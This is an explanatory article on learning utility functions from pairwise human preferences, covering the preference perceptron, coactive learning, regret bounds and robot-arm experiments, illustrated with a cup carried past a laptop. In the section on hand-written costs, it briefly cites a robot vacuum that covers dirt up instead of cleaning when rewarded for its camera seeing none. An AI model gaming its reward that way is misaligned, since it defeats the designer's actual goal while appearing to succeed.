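# Learning a utility function directly from preferences, and what happens when human feedback is noisy or changes

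## What it means to learn a utility function from preferences

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from comparisons between options rather than from scores or correct answers. A person sees two robot motions, or two written answers to the same question, and says which is better. From many such judgements, the system estimates a utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for the options the person prefers. It can then search for the behaviour with the highest number. This approach suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it.

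Much of the work comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In 2011, two groups independently proposed replacing that reward with preferences, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The broader family of methods that followed, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has been decisive in training large language models.

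### A robot, a cup and a laptop

A robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. The owner wants the cup kept upright and well away from the laptop, but the arm cannot always do both. Robotics researchers have studied similar tasks. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a household robot that should move a glass of water upright, without jerks and at a safe distance from electronic devices. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a robot that brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table where someone is sitting.

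The rater is the person whose preferences the system learns from. A trajectory is one complete piece of behaviour that the rater can judge, here a single motion of the arm from start to finish. A preference is the rater's judgement that one trajectory is better than another. To generalise from these judgements, the system needs a description of each trajectory, usually a list of numbers called a feature vector, written φ. In the cup example the list has two entries, each between 0 and 1: clearance from the laptop and uprightness of the cup. Real systems use more entries. Jain and colleagues compute 75 numbers for the arm's posture, the object's tilt and shaking, and its distance from nearby surfaces, then add others for pairs of objects with properties such as "liquid" and "electronic".

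The simplest utility function is a weighted sum of the features, w·φ = w₁ × clearance + w₂ × uprightness. Here are three possible motions, scored with two different sets of weights:

| Motion | Clearance | Uprightness | Utility with w = (2, 1) | Utility with w = (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Wide | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

A rater with the weights (2, 1) worries mostly about the laptop and likes the wide motion best. A rater with the weights (1, 4) worries mostly about spills and ranks the motions in the opposite order. Losey and colleagues observe that people differ in their objectives, and that one person's can change from task to task and even from day to day. Nobody sees the weights. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) assume that the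 user has a hidden scoring function. They don't assume that the user could put a number on any motion, only that the user can supply preferences that reflect the hidden scores.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses what to do. Once the robot has a utility function, its policy can be as simple as carrying out whichever of the planner's proposed motions scores highest. Regret is how much true utility the agent loses by what it did, compared with the best it could have done. Jain and colleagues average it over T rounds:

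regret = (1/T) × Σ [U*(best trajectory) − U*(chosen trajectory)],

where U* is the rater's true utility. If the true weights are (2, 1) and the robot carries out the direct motion, then the middle one, then the wide one, it loses 0.9, 0.4 and 0, an average of about 0.43. Outside a simulation nobody can calculate this figure, because it depends on the hidden weights. It is still useful in proofs.

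### Three things a machine can learn from comparisons

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts the field by what the machine learns: a policy, a model that predicts preferences, or a utility function.

Direct policy learning skips scoring trajectories and adjusts the agent's behaviour until it agrees with the preferences. One method in the survey maintains a set of candidate policies, asks the rater to compare motions produced by two of them, and ranks the policies by how often their motions win. Since each answer concerns only one pair of policies, the method cannot reuse old answers and needs many new ones. Kaufmann and colleagues report that direct policy learning was rare for a long time, and that interest revived with language models. A prominent example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model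 on comparisons without a separate scoring model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the difference in reward between two answers as becoming implicit in DPO.

A preference model predicts which of two options the rater would choose. In the version that Wirth and colleagues describe, a classifier makes this prediction for each pair of actions available to the agent. Each prediction counts as a vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

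A utility function, by contrast, gives a number to one trajectory at a time, so the system can score new behaviour without asking the rater again. Suppose the system has learned the weights (2, 1) and the planner produces a fourth motion, with clearance 0.7 and uprightness 0.9. Its utility is 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.3, which is higher than that of any motion in the table, so the robot can adopt it immediately.

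The risk is that the estimate is wrong. Suppose the system has learned the weights (2, 0.2) when the true weights are (2, 1). It still ranks the three motions in the table correctly, so a check against the rater's answers would not reveal the error. The planner then proposes a motion with clearance 0.9 and uprightness 0, which empties the cup on the way. The learned utility of this motion is 1.8, against 1.72 for the wide one, so the robot chooses it and spills the coffee. The wide motion was better under the rater's true weights, 2.2 against 1.8.

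A utility function also uses the rater's answers more efficiently. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares it with a preference model in a small theoretical example with K options and n answers for each pair. The preference model estimates each pair from that pair's n answers alone. The utility estimate for an option uses all K − 1 comparisons that include it, so the guaranteed limit on its error is smaller by a factor of order √K. For three options the two limits are almost the same. For 100 options, with a 5% chance that a guarantee fails, the preference model's limit is about six times as large. These limits are worst-case bounds, not measured errors, and the advantage depends on the paper's assumption that the rater's true preferences come from a single score per option.

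Much of the recent literature calls the learned function a "reward model", but Wirth and colleagues prefer "utility function" to distinguish it from a fixed reward. Their estimate may shift if the rater's standard changes over time, which is called preference drift. They add that the rater may judge by something the learner cannot reconstruct from the robot's current state and action, such as a memory of how the last cup was spilled. The learner then only needs to find a function that leads to the same best behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses the term "reward model" but takes a similar view, describing it as an approximation to human preferences because nobody observes the true reward.

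### Two meanings of "no explicit cost function"

Descriptions of preference learning often include the phrase "without an explicit cost function", which can mean two quite different things.

A motion planner for a robot carrying a cup normally minimises a cost that a designer has written in advance, with so many points for each centimetre too close to a laptop and so many for each degree of tilt. Preference learning replaces this formula with a rater's comparisons. Jain and colleagues argue that designers could not realistically write the formula anyway, because the right preferences are hard to anticipate without knowing where and how people will use the robot. Wirth and colleagues list several ways in which hand-written rewards go wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. A designer with several aims, such as keeping the cup level and away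 from the laptop, has to set a trade-off between them that nobody knows. And where the agent should avoid an outcome above all else, such as a patient's death in cancer treatment, the designer has to invent a finite penalty for it.

The other meaning concerns how well the utility function fits the data. Most methods find the weights by minimising a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a utility function fits the recorded preferences. The crudest loss counts the preferences that the utility function contradicts. If the only recorded preference is for the wide motion over the direct one, the weights (2, 1) have a loss of 0 and the weights (1, 4) a loss of 1. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues found only one approach that didn't explicitly state a loss. In that approach, Jain and colleagues update w directly by adding the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other.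 Wirth and colleagues point out that this update still has an implicit loss, since the same step follows from a linear loss equal to the utility of the other trajectory minus that of the preferred one.

Most methods therefore lack a cost function in the first sense but have an elaborate loss function in the second. The robot can still end up with a cost to minimise, because a learned utility with its sign reversed is a cost. Jain and colleagues describe their own problem as learning a cost over trajectories.

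### When a utility function exists

A utility function can represent a rater's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two trajectories, the rater either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitive means that a rater who prefers wide to middle and middle to direct also prefers wide to direct. For a finite list of trajectories, these two conditions are enough, because one can rank the list and give better ranks higher numbers. Wirth and colleagues mention only the absence of incomparable pairs, which is too weak because a rater can compare every pair and still prefer wide to middle, middle to direct, and direct to wide.

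A rater might decide by clearance when two motions differ in it by more than 0.4, and otherwise by uprightness. This rater prefers direct to middle and middle to wide, because the cup is more upright in each case. But direct and wide differ in clearance by 0.6, so the rater prefers wide to direct. These answers form a cycle, so no three utilities can reproduce them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same general cause for cycles in human preferences, which is that different attributes dominate different comparisons. A learner that fits a utility function to such answers will still produce weights, but they will contradict at least one of the three answers. A preference model can represent such cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that do this by scoring the pair as a whole, with the sign reversed when the two options change places.

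Completeness can fail when the rater has several criteria and no settled way to trade them off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models such a rater as drawing new weights at random each time someone forces a choice. The owner of the cup might then use weights (2, 1) in the morning and (1, 4) in the afternoon, and give contradictory answers without making a mistake or changing their mind. Such a person is not obviously irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require complete preferences, and most decision theorists require only that a person could extend incomplete preferences into a complete, coherent set.

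With infinitely many possible motions, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. For example, a rater might always prefer the motion with greater clearance, however small the difference, and consider uprightness only when clearance is exactly equal. These preferences are complete and transitive, but if both features vary continuously, no function that assigns each motion a single real number can represent them. Theorists add a continuity condition to exclude such cases.

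The weighted sum w·φ also assumes that more of a feature is always better or always worse. Some owners might like a clearance of 0.5 best, because a wider swing takes too long. Their preferences can still be consistent, but a fixed weight on clearance can't represent them. The designer would have to add a feature for duration or use a non-linear function.

### What preferences leave open

If one utility function fits the preferences, others fit them equally well. Squaring the utilities 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2 gives 1.69, 3.24 and 4.84, which put the motions in the same order. The difference is harmless if the robot can always carry out the motion it chooses, but it can matter when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a joint sometimes sticks, so that half of all attempts at the wide motion turn into the direct one. With the original utilities, attempting the wide motion is worth 1.75 on average, so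 the robot should choose the middle motion, which is worth 1.8. With the squared utilities, the attempt is worth 3.265 on average, so the robot should choose it over the middle motion at 3.24. Comparing the motions in pairs can't show which set of utilities is right.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of feedback leave undetermined even with unlimited data. Error-free comparisons determine only the order of the utilities. If the rater can also compare gambles, such as the sticking joint against the reliable middle motion, the answers determine the utilities up to a positive affine change, which means that multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each would fit the answers equally well.

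A rater who makes mistakes can reveal more about their utility function than one who makes none. Suppose the chance of each answer is a logistic function of the difference in utility, as in the Bradley–Terry model. With the weights (2, 1), the rater chooses the wide motion over the direct one 71% of the time. Doubling both weights raises this to 86%, whereas an error-free rater would choose the wide motion every time in both cases. The learner can therefore infer the size of the utility differences from how often the rater makes mistakes. If it knows how noisy the rater is, it can determine the utility function up to an added constant. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise, and people rarely behave exactly as such models assume.

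Real preference records are finite, so many more utility functions fit them. A single preference for the wide motion over the direct one is consistent with every pair of weights for which 0.6w₁ − 0.3w₂ > 0, which means every pair where w₂ is less than twice w₁. A learning method has to choose one of these pairs.

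## Updating the utility directly from each preference

The simplest method starts with every weight at zero and moves the weights after each preference. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, introduced it as the preference perceptron. Each round has three steps:

1. The robot receives a task and shows the trajectory with the highest utility under its current weights.
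2. The rater accepts this trajectory or returns a better one, which need not be the best possible.
3. The robot adds the features of the returned trajectory to its weights and subtracts those of the trajectory it showed:

w ← w + φ(returned) − φ(shown)

The next round may use the same task or a new one. If the rater accepts what the robot showed, the two feature vectors are the same, so the weights don't change.

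The update always raises the utility of the returned trajectory relative to the shown one. If d is the returned trajectory's feature vector minus the shown one's, the update increases the utility gap between them from w·d to w·d + ‖d‖², where ‖d‖ is the length of d. This increase may not be enough to reverse the robot's ranking of the two. Some versions multiply d by a step size. If the weights start at zero, a constant step size scales them all equally, so it never changes which trajectory scores highest.

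### Two tasks with the cup

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot now measures clearance and uprightness on a scale from 0 to 3, and the owner cares twice as much about uprightness as about clearance. The true weights, written w*, are (1, 2). The robot faces two tasks, on two differently arranged desks:

| Task | Motion | Clearance | Uprightness | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
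| 1 | B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | C | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | D | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | E | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

In Task 1 the robot's weights are (0, 0), so every motion has a utility of zero and the robot shows A, the first on its list. The rater prefers B. The update adds (1, 2) − (3, 0) = (−2, 2) to the weights, so the new weights are (−2, 2). Under these weights A scores −6, B scores 2 and C scores 6. The robot now picks C, the motion with the highest true utility, although the rater has given no feedback on C.

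The weights are still badly wrong, because the negative weight on clearance rewards passing close to the laptop. The rater accepted less clearance in exchange for a more upright cup, and one comparison isn't enough to tell this trade-off from a dislike of clearance. In Task 2 this error leads the robot to show E, which scores 5 against −2 for D. The rater prefers D, so the update adds (3, 2) − (0, 2.5) = (3, −0.5), and the weights become (1, 1.5). Now D scores 6 and E scores 3.75. In Task 1 the three motions score 3, 4 and 4.5, so C still wins, and the robot is right on both tasks after two answers.

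### From search engines to robot arms

The perceptron is a much older algorithm for classification. When it chooses the wrong class, it adds the features of the correct answer to its weights and subtracts those of its own answer, so someone has to supply the correct answer. Shivaswamy and Joachims kept almost the same update but showed that the supplied answer only has to be better than the one displayed. They had search engines in mind. If a search engine lists results A to E and the user clicks on C and D, we can infer that the user would have preferred a list with C and D at the top, even though that list is probably not the best possible one.

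Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, named this kind of interaction coactive learning. They tested the perceptron update on a Yahoo dataset of search results that people had rated for relevance, and compared it with a ranking support vector machine, which fits its weights by solving an optimisation problem over all the answers collected so far. The perceptron had significantly lower regret over most of the run and finished in about 30 minutes, while the support vector machine took about 20 hours on the same machine. The support vector machine might have done better with more frequent retraining, but that would have taken prohibitively long.

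Jain and colleagues brought the method to robot arms in two conference papers in 2013, followed by a journal version with a proof of the regret bound. Their Trajectory Preference Perceptron has one set of weights for the object's interactions with its surroundings and another for the arm's and object's movements. It updates both sets in the same way, which is equivalent to updating one long vector. This is the approach that Wirth and colleagues found in their survey to have no explicitly stated loss.

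*Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) uses an idea from the optimisation literature of the 1970s to explain why the rater's answer only has to be better, not the best. A method that improves its estimate step by step only needs steps that, on average, have a positive inner product with the ideal direction. Here each real improvement by the rater gives a step d with w*·d > 0, because w*·d equals the utility the rater gained.

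### How much better the returned trajectory must be

A guarantee needs more than "better". If the rater always returned a trajectory that was better by a millionth, the robot could learn very little from it. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore compare the improvement with the largest improvement available. Feedback is strictly α-informative, for some α between 0 and 1 (1 included), if in every round

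U*(returned) − U*(shown) ≥ α × [U*(best) − U*(shown)].

With α = 0.5, the rater always recovers at least half of the utility that the robot's choice lost. In Task 1, the best motion has 3 more utility than A and the rater's motion has 2 more, so the rater recovers 2/3 of the loss. In Task 2, the rater returns the best motion, so the fraction is 1. The feedback in the example is therefore strictly α-informative with α = 2/3.

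Real raters will sometimes fall short of any fixed fraction. The general definition allows for this with a slack variable ξ for each round:

U*(returned) − U*(shown) ≥ α × [U*(best) − U*(shown)] − ξ.

Slack is the amount by which the improvement falls short of the target. A rater creates slack by returning a worse trajectory by mistake, or by making only a tiny improvement when a large one was available. With enough slack, the definition covers any feedback. The amount of slack also depends on α. If we set α = 1 for the cup, the rater would have had to return C in Task 1 to meet the target, so that round has a slack of 1.

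In their 2015 paper, Shivaswamy and Joachims replace the inequality with an equation and allow slack to be negative. A round in which the rater does better than α requires can then make up for one in which the rater does worse. Another version of theirs requires the improvement only on average over the rater's possible responses. Jain and colleagues use that version for robots because it leaves room for imperfect feedback. In all of these versions, the robot doesn't need to know α or the slack, because both appear only in the analysis.

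### The regret bound and its proof

Let R be an upper limit on the length of any feature vector, and let ‖w*‖ be the length of the true weight vector. After T rounds, the preference perceptron satisfies

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (Σ ξ) / (αT).

The part with √T is a learning term, which halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The rest is a slack term, equal to the average slack divided by α. If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1 and α is 0.5, the most utility that can be lost in a single round is 2, and the learning term is 0.2 after 400 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000.

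The proof compares a limit on how fast the weights can grow with how far every real improvement by the rater moves them in the direction of w*.

1. **The weights grow slowly.** If w is the weight vector before an update and w′ the one after it, then ‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + 2w·d + ‖d‖². The term w·d is the current utility of the returned trajectory minus that of the shown one. The robot showed the trajectory with the highest current utility, so w·d is zero or negative. The term ‖d‖² is at most 4R², because two vectors no longer than R are at most 2R apart. Each round therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length. After T rounds the squared length is at most 4R²T, and the length at most 2R√T.
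2. **Improvements add up.** The final weight vector is the sum of all the differences d. Its inner product with w* is therefore the sum of all the values w*·d, which is the total true utility that the rater's corrections gained.
3. **The total gain is limited.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The total gain is therefore at most 2R√T × ‖w*‖.
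4. **Limited gain means limited regret.** By the definition of α-informative feedback, the total gain is at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. So α × (total regret) − Σ ξ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T. Moving the slack to the other side and dividing by αT gives the bound.

If the robot kept making serious mistakes and the rater kept correcting them, the total gain would grow in proportion to T. It can only grow in proportion to √T, so the mistakes must become rarer or smaller.

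In the cup example, the final weights (1, 1.5) have an inner product of 4 with w* = (1, 2), the sum of the gains of 2 from each task. The squared length of w was 8 after Task 1 and fell to 3.25 after Task 2. It fell because the robot had scored D 7 points below E, which contributed −14 and outweighed the 9.25 from ‖d‖².

Only the first step of the proof requires the robot to show the trajectory it scores highest. Suppose the robot has the weights (1, 1.5) and shows A in Task 1 as an experiment, although C has the highest utility. The rater truthfully returns C. The robot already ranked C above A and needs no correction, but the update still adds (−3, 3), which changes the weights to (−2, 4.5). In Task 2 these weights give 3 to D and 11.25 to E, so the robot now gets Task 2 wrong again.

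### How tight the bound is

The bound is very loose for the cup. The robot loses 3 in the first round, 2 in the second, and nothing after that if the same two tasks keep alternating, so its average regret over 100 rounds is 0.05. The longest feature vector, D, has length about 3.6, and ‖w*‖ is about 2.2, so the bound with α = 2/3 is about 2.4. The bound holds for all values of α at once, so choosing a different one can tighten it. With α = 1 and a slack of 1 in the first round, it falls to about 1.6.

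Shivaswamy and Joachims's experiments show the same looseness on a larger scale. They simulated some users who met the strict condition with α = 1 and others with α = 0.1. The learning term is ten times as large for α = 0.1, but the measured difference in regret was much smaller, because a user who only has to recover a tenth of the lost utility will often recover far more.

However, no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this by constructing T tasks, each of which depends on a feature that no other task uses, so earlier answers don't help with later tasks. Each task has two options, and whichever the algorithm chooses, one can set the true weight on that feature so that the other option is better. If ‖w*‖ = 1, the algorithm loses 2/√T in every round, which equals the upper bound when R and α are also 1.

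This worst case needs as many features as rounds. A robot with two features and thousands of rounds may do much better, as in the cup example. The bound holds however the tasks arise, even if they differ in every round and aren't random samples from a fixed population. It depends on the number of features only through R, which tends to increase as features are added.

### What the bound does not guarantee

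The update does not guarantee that the robot finds w*. Jain and colleagues write that their learned scoring function converges in theory to the user's hidden one, but their theorem only limits regret. In the cup example, the weights stop at (1, 1.5), and more rounds of the same two tasks won't move them to (1, 2), because any weights with a positive w₁ and with w₂ between one and six times w₁ choose correctly in both tasks. Error-free comparisons can't reveal the length of w* either.

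Nor does every update make the robot better. Add a third task with two motions, F = (1.8, 1) and G = (0, 2). Their true utilities are 3.8 and 4, so the rater slightly prefers G. With the weights (1, 1.5) the robot shows F, which scores 3.3 against 3. If the three tasks take turns, and the rater always returns the better motion shown here, learning goes as follows:

| Round | Task | Shown | Returned | Regret | Weights afterwards |
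|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | B | 3 | (−2, 2) |
| 2 | 2 | E | D | 2 | (1, 1.5) |
| 3 | 3 | F | G | 0.2 | (−0.8, 2.5) |
| 4 | 1 | C | C | 0 | (−0.8, 2.5) |
| 5 | 2 | E | D | 2 | (2.2, 2) |
| 6 | 3 | F | G | 0.2 | (0.4, 3) |
| 7 | 1 | C | C | 0 | (0.4, 3) |
| 8 | 2 | E | D | 2 | (3.4, 2.5) |
| 9 | 3 | F | G | 0.2 | (1.6, 3.5) |

The weights (1.6, 3.5) select the right motion on all three tasks, so the robot makes no more mistakes. But the update that corrected a loss of 0.2 in round 3 caused a loss of 2 in round 5. The size of an update depends on how much the two motions differ in their features, not on how much the rater cares about the difference. A bound on average regret does not rule out such relapses, and for a robot that carries coffee past a laptop, one bad round late in training may matter more than the average.

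Missing features are a more lasting problem. Suppose the owner also dislikes motor noise, and two motions have the same clearance and uprightness but one is quieter. The rater returns the quieter one. The feature difference is (0, 0), so the update changes nothing, however often the rater repeats the correction. The bound still holds formally if we choose some w* for the features the robot has, but the rater's answers then produce slack round after round. If the average slack stays at 0.1 and α is 0.5, the slack term stays at 0.2 however long the robot trains. In the Yahoo experiments, when Shivaswamy and Joachims used the actual relevance ratings as feedback, regret settled above zero. No weighted sum of the dataset's features fits those ratings perfectly.

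The bound is also weak when the rater's errors are large or systematic. *Coactive Learning* and its predecessors count all such errors in the slack term without trying to reduce them. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) reports that these algorithms can become unstable under strong noise and bias.

### Planners that miss the maximum

A robot arm has infinitely many possible motions, so its planner can't score them all. Jain and colleagues have the planner sample a set of trajectories and show the one with the highest utility in that set. If the rater picks another trajectory from the robot's ranked list, that trajectory's current utility can't be higher than the top one's, so w·d is zero or negative, as the proof requires. Raters can also take hold of the arm and correct part of the motion. Their proof assumes that the corrected trajectory doesn't have a higher current utility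 than the one shown, but it could if the planner never sampled it.

A planner that fails repeatedly can keep regret high and slow learning on later tasks. Suppose that in Task 1 the planner finds only A, and the rater returns B each time. Every round adds (−2, 2) to the weights, although the learned utility has ranked B above A since the first correction. After 100 rounds the weights are (−200, 200). Their length has grown in proportion to T, not √T, and the regret is still 3 in every round. If the robot then moves on to Task 2, the rater has to correct it 76 times before it shows D.

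Two published extensions deal with weaker planners. In *Learning to Diversify from Implicit Feedback*, Raman, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) studied news recommendations for readers who want articles on several topics, not five on the same one. Finding the best set of articles is hard, so their algorithm builds the set greedily, adding whichever article raises the utility most at each step, and leaves the update unchanged. For utilities with diminishing returns, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum utility.

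The paper's regret bound has an additional term that does not shrink as T grows. If the planner always achieves at least a fraction 1/(1 + β) of the maximum utility, this term is √(2β) × R‖w*‖/α. For a planner that guarantees 63% of the maximum, β is about 0.58. (The paper gives 1/(e + 1), or about 0.27, but its own approximation factor implies 1/(e − 1).) With R and ‖w*‖ at 1 and α at 0.5, the extra term is then about 2.2, which is more than the robot could lose in a round. Reducing it to 0.2 would require a planner that always comes within about half a percent of the maximum. The 63% figure also requires non-negative weights, and the update can produce negative ones, as it did in Task 1.

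In practice the method worked much better than this suggests. Raman and colleagues simulated readers with five separate interests. At first the top five articles covered barely one of those interests, but after about 30 rounds they covered more than three on average. Even with poor feedback (α = 0.2), coverage more than doubled within 100 rounds. The researchers also note that greedy planning usually comes much closer to the maximum than it does in the worst case.

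*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) requires less of both the planner and the expert who gives feedback. In its example of planning a delivery route, neither has to find the best route overall. The planner only has to find a route that no single small edit would improve according to its current utility. The expert then makes a series of small edits, each of which raises the true utility by at least some amount κ, and stops when no such edit remains.

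This creates the same problem with the proof, since the expert's final route might have a higher current utility than the planner's. Goetschalckx and colleagues solve it by having the learner update from the last edited route whose current utility is no higher than the planner's. At least one such route exists because the planner's route was already locally optimal, so the first edit can't have raised the current utility.

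They then bound the expert's effort rather than the regret. For the direct update, the average number of edits per task is at most 2R‖w*‖/(κ√T). They also propose multiplying each update by the number of edits the expert made, so that a route that needed ten edits moves the weights more than a route that needed one. The bound then becomes 4R²‖w*‖²/(κ²T). With R and ‖w*‖ at 1 and κ at 0.1, both bounds are one edit per task after 400 tasks. After 10,000 tasks, the bound is 0.2 for the direct update and 0.04 for the effort-weighted update, so the latter allows at most 400 edits in total. These bounds count only the edits up to the route used for learning, so the expert's full effort could be greater.

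A low edit count does not imply low regret. An expert who can only make small changes may accept a route even when a completely different one would be far better.

In experiments, the effort-weighted update performed best on path planning and on routing a single salesperson. It performed worst with four salespeople and no noise, and the direct update beat it on the Yahoo data. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest that early tasks need so many edits that they cause very large changes to the weights, which later small corrections take a long time to undo. When they limited the number of edits the simulated expert would make on the Yahoo data, the effort-weighted update did almost as well as the direct one. They also tried making the smallest change to the weights that fixes the latest mistake with a set margin. This performed worst overall, probably because it changes the weights too much after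 each noisy correction.

### Convex losses and other kinds of feedback

Average regret treats ten losses of 0.2 as equal to one loss of 2, but the laptop's owner may mind the single large loss more. Shivaswamy and Joachims also analyse the case where the harm is a convex function of the utility lost. For example, the owner might not notice losses below 0.1 and mind larger ones in proportion to the excess. This loss function measures how much a mistake harms the rater, not how well the weights fit the recorded preferences, and the robot has no access to it.

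The algorithm needs two changes. First, the robot multiplies the update in round t by 1/√t, so later corrections move the weights less. Second, if an update takes the weights outside a fixed, bounded set, the robot moves them back to the nearest point in the set. With strictly α-informative feedback, the average loss then approaches the lowest achievable loss at the same 1/√T rate, though with larger constants. For ordinary regret, it is enough if the slack averages out to zero over time, but for convex losses Shivaswamy and Joachims count only the positive slack, so unusually good feedback in one round can't compensate for bad feedback in another.

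If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere as the square of the lost utility does, their 2015 paper improves the rate to log(T)/T. At 10,000 rounds, this is about a tenth of 1/√T. The method scales each step using a record of how past feature differences relate to each other. But the bound grows with the number of features, and the time for each update grows with the cube of that number. This could be a problem with the hundreds of features that a real robot or search engine uses, though not with the cup's two. The authors recommend the method mainly for data with little noise.

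*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) extends α-informative feedback to raters who don't return a trajectory. A rater might nudge the steering of a small robot car or tell it to avoid doors. The method converts each piece of feedback into a score for every available action. The best action under this score must recover at least a fraction α of the utility that the robot's own choice lost. Under some further assumptions, average regret again falls at the 1/√T rate.

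The preference perceptron fits into Schmittle and colleagues' framework but does not satisfy all of its assumptions. For the perceptron, their general theorem gives an upper bound on average regret, but that bound never falls to zero. To recover the 1/√T rate, they return to the perceptron's original proof, which assumes that the utility is a weighted sum and that the robot shows its current best option.

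## Collecting feedback the update can use

In each round, the direct update needs the trajectory the robot showed and one the rater prefers. Raters can supply the preferred one by choosing between two options, picking from a ranked list, moving the robot's arm by hand or editing a text. Giving raters more freedom to change what the robot offered can lead to larger improvements, but it also makes it harder to tell which changes they intended.

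### Choosing from what the robot offers

The rater only has to watch two motions and name the better one. From this, the robot learns which has the higher utility but not by how much. As Bıyık notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), each comparison carries only a small amount of information, so it helps if the robot selects its questions carefully.

How much the robot learns from a comparison depends heavily on where the second option comes from. If the robot pairs its current best motion with a random one, the random one will usually be worse once the robot has learned a little. The rater then confirms the robot's choice, and the weights don't change. There may be a much better motion, but the rater can't ask for it, just as a rater in Task 1 who sees only A and B can't ask for C.

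A ranked list offers more choice. In Jain and colleagues' version, the rater watches the robot's highest-scoring motions in order on a touch screen and clicks the first one that is better than the top one. The robot infers that the clicked motion is better than the top one, and learns nothing about those further down. This fails when every motion on the list is bad but their order is correct, because the rater has nothing to click and the robot cannot distinguish this from approval. The robot also learned more slowly when the list held five random motions instead of its own top five.

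Schmittle and colleagues compared forms of feedback in simulation, with a small car that had to drive through three households. The simulated teacher either named the best of 64 possible manoeuvres, chose between the car's manoeuvre and a random one, or gave rough instructions such as "avoid doors". Naming the best manoeuvre took the fewest corrections in every household. The ranking of the other two varied by household.

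### Experiments with two robots

Jain and colleagues tested the direct update on two robots with two arms each: a PR2 for 35 household tasks and a Baxter for 16 grocery checkout tasks. The tasks included pouring water, moving eggs and carrying a knife near a person. Besides re-ranking trajectories, raters could correct a waypoint, which is one position of the arm along its path. They moved Baxter's arm by hand, which is easy because its motors cancel out gravity when someone holds the wrist. The PR2 lacks this mode, so raters dragged the waypoint on a computer screen. In both cases, the update treats the corrected trajectory as better than the one the robot proposed. A waypoint correction can help when every trajectory on the robot's list is bad, and it can also fix a small fault in a good one.

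To measure the results, experts rated 1,300 grocery and 2,100 household trajectories from 1 to 5. The robots never saw these ratings. The main score, nDCG@1, is the expert rating of the robot's top-ranked trajectory divided by the best rating available. If the robot puts a trajectory rated 4 first when there is one rated 5, it scores 0.8. Jain and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 rounds of feedback, with every learner starting each task from scratch:

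| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Direct update | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The hand-written preferences worked well for some tasks and badly for others. At the checkout, they scored 0.77 on tasks that depended on surrounding objects but only 0.33 on tasks near people. The direct update scored 0.90 on both.

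Maximum margin planning received the same feedback as the direct update but treated every returned trajectory as the best possible one. In Task 1 of the cup example, it would rank B above C, although the rater prefers C. Such errors accumulate because the method retrains on all earlier feedback. It did badly even though the researchers gave it an unfair advantage by choosing one of its settings with hindsight.

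The robot's learning also carried over to new tasks. Jain and colleagues trained it on similar tasks, then changed the object, the surroundings or both. The pre-trained robot started with better rankings than an untrained one, which eventually caught up. Changing both the object and the surroundings made the new task harder than changing only one. The researchers also trained a ranking support vector machine on the experts' ratings. On new tasks, it did better than the direct update at first, but the direct update overtook it after about five rounds of feedback. The support vector machine couldn't improve during those rounds because it needed expert ratings for the new task to do so.

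Seven students then trained the robots themselves, five on Baxter and two on the PR2. Each worked through ten tasks and gave feedback until satisfied with the top-ranked trajectory. On average, they used about three re-rankings and two waypoint corrections per task. Tasks on Baxter took an average of 5.5 minutes, with individual averages from 4.6 to 7.8. People used re-ranking more often, which Jain and colleagues suggest is a sign that it is easier. But one waypoint correction may improve a trajectory as much as several re-rankings, so the counts don't show which is easier. People also relied more on waypoint corrections as tasks became harder.

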